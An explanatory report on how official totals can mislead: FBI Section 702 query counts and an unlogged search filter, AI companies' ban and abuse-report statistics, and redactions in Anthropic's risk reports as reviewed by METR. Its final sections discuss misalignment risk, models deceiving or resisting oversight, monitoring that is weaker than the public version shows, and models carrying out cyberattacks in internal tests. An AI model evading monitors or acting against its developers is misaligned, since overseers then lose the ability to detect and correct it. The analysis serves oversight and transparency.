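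Suppose an agent searched for a foreign target's email address and found 2,000 messages. The search was not a U.S. person query, because the address belonged to a foreigner. The agent could then open a list of the people who had been in contact with the target, with the number of times each appeared. If the agent selected an American from the list, the system displayed only the messages involving that person, perhaps 40 of the 2,000.

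If the agent had typed the American's address into the main search box instead, the system would have prompted the agent for a written justification. Under RISAA, a supervisor or lawyer would also have had to approve the search, and the address would have counted towards the published total. With the filter, the agent could read the same 40 messages without a justification or approval, and the address would not be counted.

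The FBI treated the filter as a way of sorting results. In February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new query, because the system used the selected person's account as a search term. The FBI turned the filter off later that month, rebuilt the system to record each use and show agents the usual prompts, and turned the filter back on later in 2025 with the department's agreement.

Nobody can work out how many filter searches the FBI made before the change, because the system did not record them. This gap is worse than the one the legal exemption created, because the FBI still recorded its ordinary searches while it was exempt, and ODNI could later publish a total for 2021. In the chain formula, the exemption affected only c, the reportable share, while the detection rate d was zero for filter searches.

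The filter affects every FBI total from 2021 to at least the first months of the 2025 counting year. If it dates from 2014, as the board's staff say, the 2023 total is also incomplete, although the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches* (2026) treats 2023 as the last year for which the government might have published complete data.

The trend may also be misleading. Each new form and approval slowed ordinary searches, while the filter still required neither. Agents may therefore have used the filter more, which would have moved some searches out of the published total. No public evidence shows that this happened on a large scale, but nobody can rule it out without records.

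The FBI's repair also makes the 2024 and 2025 query totals harder to compare. Uses of the rebuilt filter count as queries, so the 2025 total may include a kind of search that the 2024 total left out. This could account for some of the 34% increase.

ODNI published the 2024 total in April 2025, two months after the department had decided that filter searches were queries. Just Security criticised ODNI for not mentioning these searches. In its April 2026 report, ODNI again does not mention the filter, and states that the FBI has counted its queries consistently except for the change in the 2022 figures.

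### What a 99% compliance rate covers

The Department of Justice audited every U.S. person query that the FBI identified in the year after RISAA became law and found that 98.66% were fully compliant. *Section 702 by the Numbers* gives a similar rate, 98.9%, and labels it as covering only "FBI-Identified" queries that the department reviewed. Until February 2025, the FBI did not identify filter searches as queries, so the auditors had no record of them to check.

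The effect on the rate could be small or very large. Let N be the number of identified queries, r their compliance rate, and U the number of unrecorded filter searches for Americans. If none of the filter searches had the required approval and justification, the overall compliance rate is

r × N / (N + U)

The following table uses N = 5,500 and r = 98.66%. The values of U are invented, since nobody knows the real one.

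| Unrecorded searches (U) | Overall compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.5% |
| 5,500 | 49.3% |

Most of these would probably be failures of procedure rather than searches without a good reason. The main legal test is that a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The department thought that most filter searches would have met this test, because they only narrowed the results of earlier queries, which usually met it themselves. Of the queries the FBI did identify, 99.3% passed.

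The department acknowledged that agents might have used the filter for improper searches, including sensitive ones, but said its investigation had found no sign of this. It also told the court that it lacked the historical data to check whether the searches were compliant. Without that data, investigators would probably have found nothing even if agents had misused the filter, so their result is only weak evidence that agents did not.

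Comparisons with earlier compliance rates are also difficult because, before RISAA, the department checked samples from about 20 to 30 field offices, and one person's mistakes could change the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, the department found that 5.29% of the queries it reviewed broke the rules. Without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, the figure would have been 1.61%.

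Batches can inflate the count of violations, just as they inflate the count of queries. If two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the legal test, all 50 queries count as violations. The department identified tens of thousands of improper batch queries between 2019 and 2021, but this does not mean that agents made that many separate bad decisions. Since September 2023, when the FBI extended the lawyer's check to all batches, the department has found only a few improper batch queries.

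### The court's objections in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the Section 702 procedures for another year in a secret opinion. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the judge had raised concerns about tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use to filter raw data. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that the ruling bars the agencies from using filters to examine the messages of specific people who were in contact with targets.

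The Brennan Center concludes from press reports that the FBI had been using another filter similar to the one it turned off, apparently with the Department of Justice's approval. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the rebuilt participants filter or a separate tool. The Brennan Center also cites reports of similar tools at the NSA and the CIA, and argues that the 2025 totals for all three agencies are therefore incomplete.

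RISAA gives the government 180 days to review the court's important opinions for release. It published the previous year's renewal opinion, which described the original filter, after 178 days. The deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September. Later that month, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had still not released it. In late October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

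Some members of Congress know more. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to other senators on 3 June that the opinion describes serious abuses that affect Americans' rights, and pointed them to a classified letter with the details. The public has no comparable account and cannot tell from the 2025 totals how many searches the agencies made with the tools the court objected to.

### Whether the reforms have worked

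The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff think the reforms appear to be working. They cite the high compliance rate and the inspector general's conclusion that the FBI no longer seems to make improper searches on a wide scale. The court had also said in March 2025 that the FBI seemed to be applying the rules better. The staff consider the privacy risk from the original filter minimal, because it almost always showed messages that the agent's first search had already retrieved.

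This is a staff report, so it carries less authority than a decision of the full board would. The board has not approved it, because only one member was serving when it appeared, too few for a vote. The staff also based their analysis on the procedures the court approved in 2025, before the court raised its objections in March 2026.

The Brennan Center says that the true number of queries is unknown and that the FBI may have abused the filter without anyone noticing. It is right about the total. The filter gave agents little or no access to new messages, because its results overlapped with those of the first search. But the query count is meant to show how often the FBI singles out Americans in data it already holds, and agents could use the filter to do this as often as they liked.

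The fall in ordinary searches from 57,094 to 5,518 is still probably real. To cancel it out, agents would have had to use the filter to look up over 51,000 more American terms in 2024 than in 2023. That seems unlikely for a tool that had been available for ten years, but without records it can't be ruled out. The smaller change from 2024 to 2025 is less certain, because a modest number of filter searches could have reversed it.

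Opponents of a warrant requirement cite the low totals as proof that it is unnecessary, while Just Security responds that the low totals make it more practical. When the FBI made more than 200,000 searches a year, the government argued that warrant applications would overwhelm the courts. There would now be far fewer applications, especially because most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target. Just Security also argues that warrants would relieve agents' fear of discipline, because a weak application would only be refused.

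Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but its rules still apply to surveillance under existing court orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). In November, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some Democrats wanted to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Sledge found that Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed any renewal without major reforms.

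## Counts of banned accounts and other enforcement statistics

The FBI's published count of searches fell by 95% in two years. Anthropic's count of banned accounts went the other way. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts it at 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the total for the previous half-year. Anthropic has now published four of these totals, with figures for appeals alongside:

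| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned share of appeals | Overturned share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

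Anthropic gives no reason for the jump in 2026. It did not explain the 37% fall in early 2025 either.

### What counts as a reason for a ban

Anthropic has expanded the grounds for action against users that it lists alongside its totals. In February 2025 it listed only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the August edition, kept that wording. In January 2026 Anthropic added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The totals can therefore include someone who opens an account in an unsupported country and makes a harmless request, as well as someone who asks for help with malware.

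Anthropic does not say whether the earlier totals left out bans on these other grounds, so the new wording may reflect a change in what the company counts or only a fuller description of the same count.

A ban also doesn't always mean that somebody confirmed a violation. Under its Usage Policy, Anthropic can limit, suspend or terminate a user's access when it suspects that the user broke the rules.

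*AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that the rules had since grown again, with a new provision against repeated abuse of Claude. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), it took effect on 12 November 2026, and its main sanction is to end the conversation. The provision will probably add few bans to the next total.

### Possible causes of the jump

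At least seven things could have pushed the total up. Anthropic could separate them with figures that it probably holds or could produce:

| Possible cause | Figure that would test it |
|---|---|
| More misuse | An estimate of rule-breaking from a random sample of conversations |
| Better detection | Bans by detection method, with the date when each method came into use |
| Automated sign-ups | Bans of accounts that never sent a message |
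| Regional blocking | Bans under the Supported Region Policy |
| More users | Active accounts and new sign-ups in the period |
| Wider grounds | The total recalculated with only the original ground |
| Banned users who return | Bans of accounts linked to an earlier banned account |

Appeals of Anthropic's bans rose from about 52,000 to 398,000, while the share of bans that users appealed hardly changed. Appeals should have stayed near 52,000 if Anthropic had only started deleting millions of unused accounts opened by software. The additional bans seem to have hit people who wanted their accounts back about as often as earlier bans did, unless the operators of fake accounts also automate their appeals.

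The wider grounds alone are a weak explanation for the eightfold rise. Anthropic introduced the new wording with its total for late 2025, which was about twice the previous one, and the eightfold rise came half a year later under the same wording. But Anthropic could have started to enforce the regional rule more strictly in 2026. In October, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic had suspended them after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the complaints came after the period that the 11.4 million figure covers.

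Growth in the number of users could explain a good part of the rise in bans. Anthropic publishes almost nothing about how many people use Claude. For the European Union, it says only that its monthly users in the six months to October 2025 were "well below" 45 million, the threshold for stricter regulation. Revenue is a rough substitute. Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), imply that its revenue averaged $8.1 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025 it was $1.4 billion. If the number of accounts had grown as fast as revenue, about sixfold, that would explain most of the rise in bans. The number of accounts probably grew more slowly, because existing customers can also spend more.

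In the same filings, Anthropic told investors that customers who violated its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. Unlike the ban total, which counts an abandoned free account the same as a company that spends millions, this estimate weights customers by what they pay and is given as a share of a known total.

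This estimate is stronger evidence than the ban total of 11.4 million. A company that had banned almost only spam accounts could have published the same total, but it would have had no reason to tell investors that rule-breakers brought in so much money. The estimate does not show how dangerous these customers were. They broke usage policies or commercial terms, and the filings do not identify them or separate the two groups. Some of the revenue from them may also have come from permitted use.

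Anthropic told investors that the estimate may change as it finds violations it had missed. It also warned that users it removes may return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). One person can therefore account for many bans. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026, so the total for the second half of the year could well rise again even if users behave no worse.

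### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in late 2025, which is 3.3% of the 52,000 appeals and 0.12% of the 1.45 million bans. Neither percentage measures the rate of wrongful bans.

The first percentage covers only people who appealed. An innocent user has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with 200 accounts, which makes errors look more common than they are. But Anthropic reviews its own decisions and may reject appeals from innocent users. Reading the second percentage as an error rate assumes that everyone who did not appeal deserved the ban. Some innocent users don't appeal because they don't notice the ban, don't expect to win, or find it quicker to open another account.

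Let w be the share of bans that are wrong, a the chance that a wrongly banned user appeals, and s the chance that such an appeal succeeds. If Anthropic never reinstates a user who did break the rules, then

overturned share of bans = w × a × s

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate the left-hand side, but a and s are unknown. Two sets of invented values give very different results:

| Assumption | Wrongful bans, Jul–Dec 2025 | Wrongful bans, Jan–Jun 2026 |
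|---|---|---|
| 50% of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them succeed | 4,250 (0.3% of bans) | 105,000 (0.9%) |
| 5% of wrongly banned users appeal and 50% of them succeed | 68,000 (4.7% of bans) | 1.68 million (14.7%) |

Timing is also a problem because Anthropic may decide an appeal in the half-year after the ban. This matters most when the number of bans is changing fast.

Most appeals would fail if nearly all the bans were justified, so a high failure rate does not by itself show that bans are arbitrary. Many readers have nonetheless taken the appeal figures as proof that they are. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article whose headline calls the bans outrageous, treats the failure of nine in ten appeals as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban 10,000 innocent users than let one offender go. The article assumes that most of those who appealed were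 heavy users who rely on Claude for their work, but Anthropic does not publish who appeals.

The change in the appeal success rate is more informative than its level. The rate tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while the share of users who appealed stayed the same. This could have happened because a new filter made more mistakes, reviewers became more generous, or users were banned on a ground they could easily disprove, such as living in an unsupported country. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

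### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies in the United States must report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. AI developers publish the number of reports they make, which is the only enforcement total that both Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their services worldwide.

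Anthropic's figures have risen from 421 in late 2024 to 613, then 5,005, and then 15,079 in early 2026. The first three count pieces of content and the fourth counts reports. A report can contain several pieces, so the fourth figure is not directly comparable with the third, the same problem as with the FBI's switch from searches to search terms. The methods changed too. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known abuse images. In the January 2026 edition, it added classifiers, which can recognise uncatalogued material.

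For early 2026, Anthropic also divided the reports by detection method. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, the classifier for new material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned other forms of exploitation, such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the published total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The new classifier does not account for the high total, since Anthropic would have made more than 12,000 reports without it. A similar breakdown of the 11.4 million bans would settle much of the argument about them.

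OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, over eight times as many as Anthropic. The ratio does not measure relative danger to children, because the two companies have different numbers of users, different products and possibly different detection rates, and they may divide the same material into a different number of reports.

OpenAI explains its counting in unusual detail. It may send several reports about one user or image, and it counts follow-up reports that add information to an earlier one. It counts an image again if it appears in another account.

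An increase in OpenAI's child exploitation reports attracted a good deal of attention in 2025. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The number of pieces of content grew 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which total is used. The average report covered 3.4 pieces in the first period and just under one in the second. Either OpenAI had begun to divide its findings into smaller reports, or the material itself had changed.

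### What the other companies publish

OpenAI does not publish a worldwide total of banned accounts on its transparency page, but it does publish detailed figures on government requests. For late 2025, it lists 75 requests for the content of users' conversations, 62 cases in which it disclosed data, and 84 affected accounts.

OpenAI's European report comes closer, dividing its actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction, although only for users in the European Union. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts two actions if it removes a piece of content and also closes the account. It also files warnings under "suspension", so the suspension total includes users who never lost access. OpenAI cautions that figures for different periods and services may not be comparable.

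Anthropic also files a European report, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only May to December 2025, so it cannot be used to explain a rise in 2026.

Google, Meta and Microsoft publish a great deal about their older services. Google's European report for early 2025 covered Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its chatbot, Gemini. Google also publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC, but not the share that relates to AI. Maynard's dashboard of European reports for late 2025 includes Microsoft's reports for Bing and LinkedIn.

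In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what they publish about misuse. Google had described how criminals and state-backed groups tried to misuse Gemini. Meta published quarterly reports about its social networks but had nothing comparable for its AI models. Elon Musk's xAI had promised "public transparency" about its risk management but did not say whether this would include reports of misuse.

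### Case studies

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed write-ups of selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns whose accounts the company had banned.

One was a Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark". Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators used a fake persona to run an organisation called the Social Research Center, and recruited local people to do research for it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the recruits wrote much of the published material themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

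In most cases, OpenAI saw the operators use ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior rather than propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that these reports gave OpenAI a view of the whole operation, including campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports are not entirely reliable, since the operators had a motive to exaggerate their success to their superiors. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of its six-level impact scale, the highest it has given to a campaign it disrupted.

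The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

If OpenAI published a count of bans, the two campaigns might add a few dozen accounts to it, and the total would convey none of this detail. Outsiders can also check parts of the case study, because the articles and the research centre's publications were public. It is therefore strong evidence that governments or their proxies use ChatGPT for covert propaganda, and that OpenAI catches some of them.

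The number of propaganda campaigns OpenAI describes is very weak evidence of how common such campaigns are, or what share OpenAI catches. OpenAI chooses which cases to describe, and it counts them in "clusters", groups of accounts that it links to one operation. In June 2026 it described two clusters that probably came from China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It described a Russian cluster that seems to have reached few people in August, and two more clusters in October, making five in five months. If OpenAI described ten in the next five months, readers could not tell whether there was more propaganda, better detection or a larger team writing the reports.

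Anthropic publishes both totals and case studies but does not connect them. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from cyberattacks to biological research. That period includes the whole half-year of the 11.4 million bans, but readers cannot tell how many of the bans fall into any of the seven areas.

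Even a very large case may barely change the total number of banned accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic banned all these accounts in the first half of 2026, they made up 0.2% of its total for that period.

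### Estimating prevalence

Social media companies faced the same problem with their counts of deleted posts. The count rises when people post more hate speech, but also when filters improve. Some platforms therefore began to estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views

The platform draws a random sample of views, and reviewers judge whether the content in each breaks the rules. In November 2020, Facebook used this method to estimate that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on its site were of hate speech. The sample includes posts that the filters missed, so the estimate does not depend on what they caught.

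A similar sample of conversations would distinguish the two hypothetical developers who each banned 1,000 accounts. In case A, 0.01% of 100 million conversations broke the rules, and in case B, 0.1% did. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 violations in case A and 100 in case B. By chance, the first count could range from about 5 to 18 and the second from about 81 to 122, but these ranges do not overlap. The developer could also estimate its detection rate. In case A, 10 violations in the sample would imply about 10,000 in all, so a developer that detected 5,000 had caught roughly half.

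Reviewing a sample works badly for rare events. Suppose ten conversations out of the 100 million involve a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. A sample of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of including any of them. If the reviewers find none, there could still be up to about 3,000 such conversations in the 100 million. A developer can improve the odds by drawing more of the sample from conversations its classifiers flag, but it then learns little about attempts the classifiers miss.

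Platforms count views because a post can reach millions of people. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one reader, so a developer would have to count conversations, users or answers instead. If a user asks for malware and the model declines, the user has broken the rules but received nothing harmful. A developer would therefore need to publish both the share of conversations with a forbidden request, which measures how users behave, and the share with a harmful answer, which measures how well the safeguards work.

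Context is harder to deal with, because a sample of single conversations would miss many violations that investigators find by looking at a whole account or a network of accounts. Reviewers can usually recognise hate speech from the post itself, but if they had sampled one of the Dark Clark conversations, they would probably have seen somebody drafting a routine progress report. Violations of the regional policy do not show in the text at all.

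The most serious objection is privacy, because reviewers would have to read the conversations of randomly chosen people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Developers could leave most of the reading to software, as Anthropic already does for enforcement, using specially instructed or trained versions of Claude to check conversations as they happen. But a prevalence estimate from the same classifiers would miss the same violations they miss in enforcement. The developer would need a different and more thorough model, and human reviewers would have to check its judgements on at least a small sample, perhaps from users who had agreed to it. The estimate would also exclude business customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping their conversations.

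OpenAI has shown that prevalence estimates are possible. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but warned that small differences in method can change the result considerably when the conversations are so rare. This estimate measured users' distress rather than rule-breaking, but a developer could estimate the prevalence of fraud or harassment in much the same way.

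### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers who withhold enforcement details usually say that publishing them could help people avoid detection and could expose users.

The concern about evasion is strongest for detection rates and for the exact signals that link a group of accounts. If a developer announced that it catches 80% of fraud but only 5% of attempts to write malware, criminals would know where to concentrate. Developers can share the signals with one another instead of publishing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how much the companies use this arrangement.

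But the argument hardly applies to a breakdown of bans by reason. A fraudster who learns that, say, six million of the 11.4 million bans were for unsupported regions does not learn how Anthropic identified those accounts. OpenAI's case studies reveal far more about what investigators can see, and OpenAI evidently considers that risk acceptable.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations and details that could let acquaintances recognise the user, but this concern applies only weakly to totals. A very small total could conceivably identify someone, such as a single ban for nuclear weapons research in a small country. Anthropic accepts some of this risk in its report on government requests, where several figures are in single digits.

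## Redaction and selection in system cards and risk reports

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans summarizes half a year of enforcement in one number. System cards and risk reports are usually much more detailed and can run to hundreds of pages about a handful of models, but the developer decides which details to include. It can redact passages before publication or leave out tests it ran.

### What a system card and a risk report contain

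Anthropic published a system card with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The card describes tests of the model's abilities, its responses to harmful requests, and its tendency to deceive people or resist oversight. It also explains the safeguards Anthropic chose for the release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the situation on 15 July and also covers models that only the company's own staff use. Its 186 pages deal with three dangers: misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic spends more than 60 pages on that danger and argues in steps:

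1. The models probably can't do much harm without being noticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment across all kinds of situations and that Anthropic has missed it.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but the expected harm from it is low.
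5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

Anthropic adds that it has considered enough kinds of danger, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

For the third step, it offers four arguments, including ones based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each supports only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are fairly independent, but not if one problem, such as a model behaving well whenever it notices a test, would undermine several at once.

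The fifth step depends heavily on monitoring. In an appendix, Anthropic describes the software that reviews what its models have done inside the company, how well that software performed in tests, and the measures that block some actions before they happen.

In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic also revealed that its staff heavily use an unreleased model, called Model 2, which it considers more capable than any model it had released by then.

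### Removed passages and unreported tests

If a developer marks a redaction, readers at least know that something is missing and can ask about it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version that included five passages that are not in the public one.

A test that the developer never reports leaves no gap on the page. Suppose a certain kind of safety test gives a clean result for 90% of safe models but also for 50% of dangerous ones, and that the results of different tests are independent. A developer reports six clean results. If it ran only those six tests, the likelihood ratio L is

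(0.5 / 0.9)^6 ≈ 0.03

A reader who began with a one in five chance that the model was dangerous should now put it below 1%.

But suppose the developer ran 20 tests and reported only six that came out clean. A dangerous model would produce at least six clean results out of 20 about 98% of the time, and a safe one almost always would. L is then about 0.98, so the reader's estimate should stay at roughly 20%. The developer could publish the same page whether it ran six tests or 20. A list of every test it ran would let readers tell the difference, even with some results redacted, because they would see 14 redacted results alongside the six clean ones.

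Safeguards can also have gaps that readers cannot see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a disclosure in the August report that most coverage had passed over. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were not running on its contractors' exchanges with its models. A developer that does not mention such a gap can describe its filters accurately and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how much they cover. The developer may have judged the gap harmless or not noticed it. The FBI's totals had a similar gap because its systems were failing to record filter searches and nobody knew.

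A developer can also make smaller errors when summarising its own evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models, partly to judge whether a model could automate research. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A single answer matters more in a small survey, though METR thought this one was too small to provide much evidence anyway.

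### METR's review of the August risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. METR used only the internal version of that report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but none of its conclusions.

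METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or could reliably stop them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt does the most to weaken the report as evidence. If the methods would have produced a verdict of "low" even if the risk were considerably higher, L is close to one, and readers learn little from the verdict. They have better reason to rely on the models' limited abilities, which outsiders can partly check.

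The withheld material included examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. METR could say this publicly but could not describe the examples, much as Senator Wyden could only hint at the contents of the surveillance court's secret opinion.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the examples could matter. The chance of a catastrophe is treated as the product of three probabilities: that an AI model is misaligned, that it is then capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards then fail. The first probability is set at 10%. The public version leads a reader to expect safeguards to fail 10% of the time, whereas the full version would have led the same reader to expect 50%.

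| | Model has a 1% chance of being capable enough | Model has a 50% chance of being capable enough |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail 10% of the time (public version) | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards fail 50% of the time (full version) | 0.05% | 2.5% |

With a weak model, a reader of the public version underestimates the risk by a factor of five, but the risk is tiny either way. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's verdict while finding the evidence for it weak. With a stronger model, a reader who makes the same mistake about monitoring underestimates a risk of one in 40. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 but not to stronger ones.

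### Why redaction can make a report more reassuring

The public version made the monitoring look better than the full version did, so readers who took it at face value were too optimistic, and they could not have discovered this from the text. If Anthropic had removed good and bad news about equally, readers would have been less certain than METR, but not systematically too optimistic or pessimistic. They could have accounted for the missing information by widening their estimates.

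This need not mean that Anthropic hid bad news on purpose. A developer can safely publish an example in which its monitoring caught a misbehaving model, but an example in which a model evaded monitoring might teach people, or later models, how to do it again. A developer that redacts only what would be dangerous to publish will therefore tend to remove failures and keep successes. Some redactions hide successes instead, for instance when a developer conceals a detection method because it works well. But readers of a redacted section on safeguards should probably assume that the full text is more worrying, even if they trust the developer.

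Commercial secrecy can also limit what developers report about automated AI research. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, a developer may have less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives. Evidence of this speedup would be especially useful to competitors, which gives the developer a reason to redact it.

In the August report, for example, Anthropic's warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of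 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. SiliconANGLE also quotes the company as publicly admitting it was "less confident" in its assessment. But "less than two" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, much like the wide bands used to report national security demands. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

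METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought July's models might already have crossed the threshold. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was still far off.

These two cases concern a single developer and a single reviewer. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so redaction can evidently be harmless. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Anthropic, since the public knows about the difference between its two versions only because it let METR read both. Outsiders cannot discover such a difference if a developer shows the full text to nobody.

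### What METR could not publish

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and this time Anthropic did redact METR's work. METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

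METR could publish part of its case, an analysis of benchmark scores. The main version found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders who see only this evidence can't tell whether the rate of improvement rose modestly or nearly tripled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

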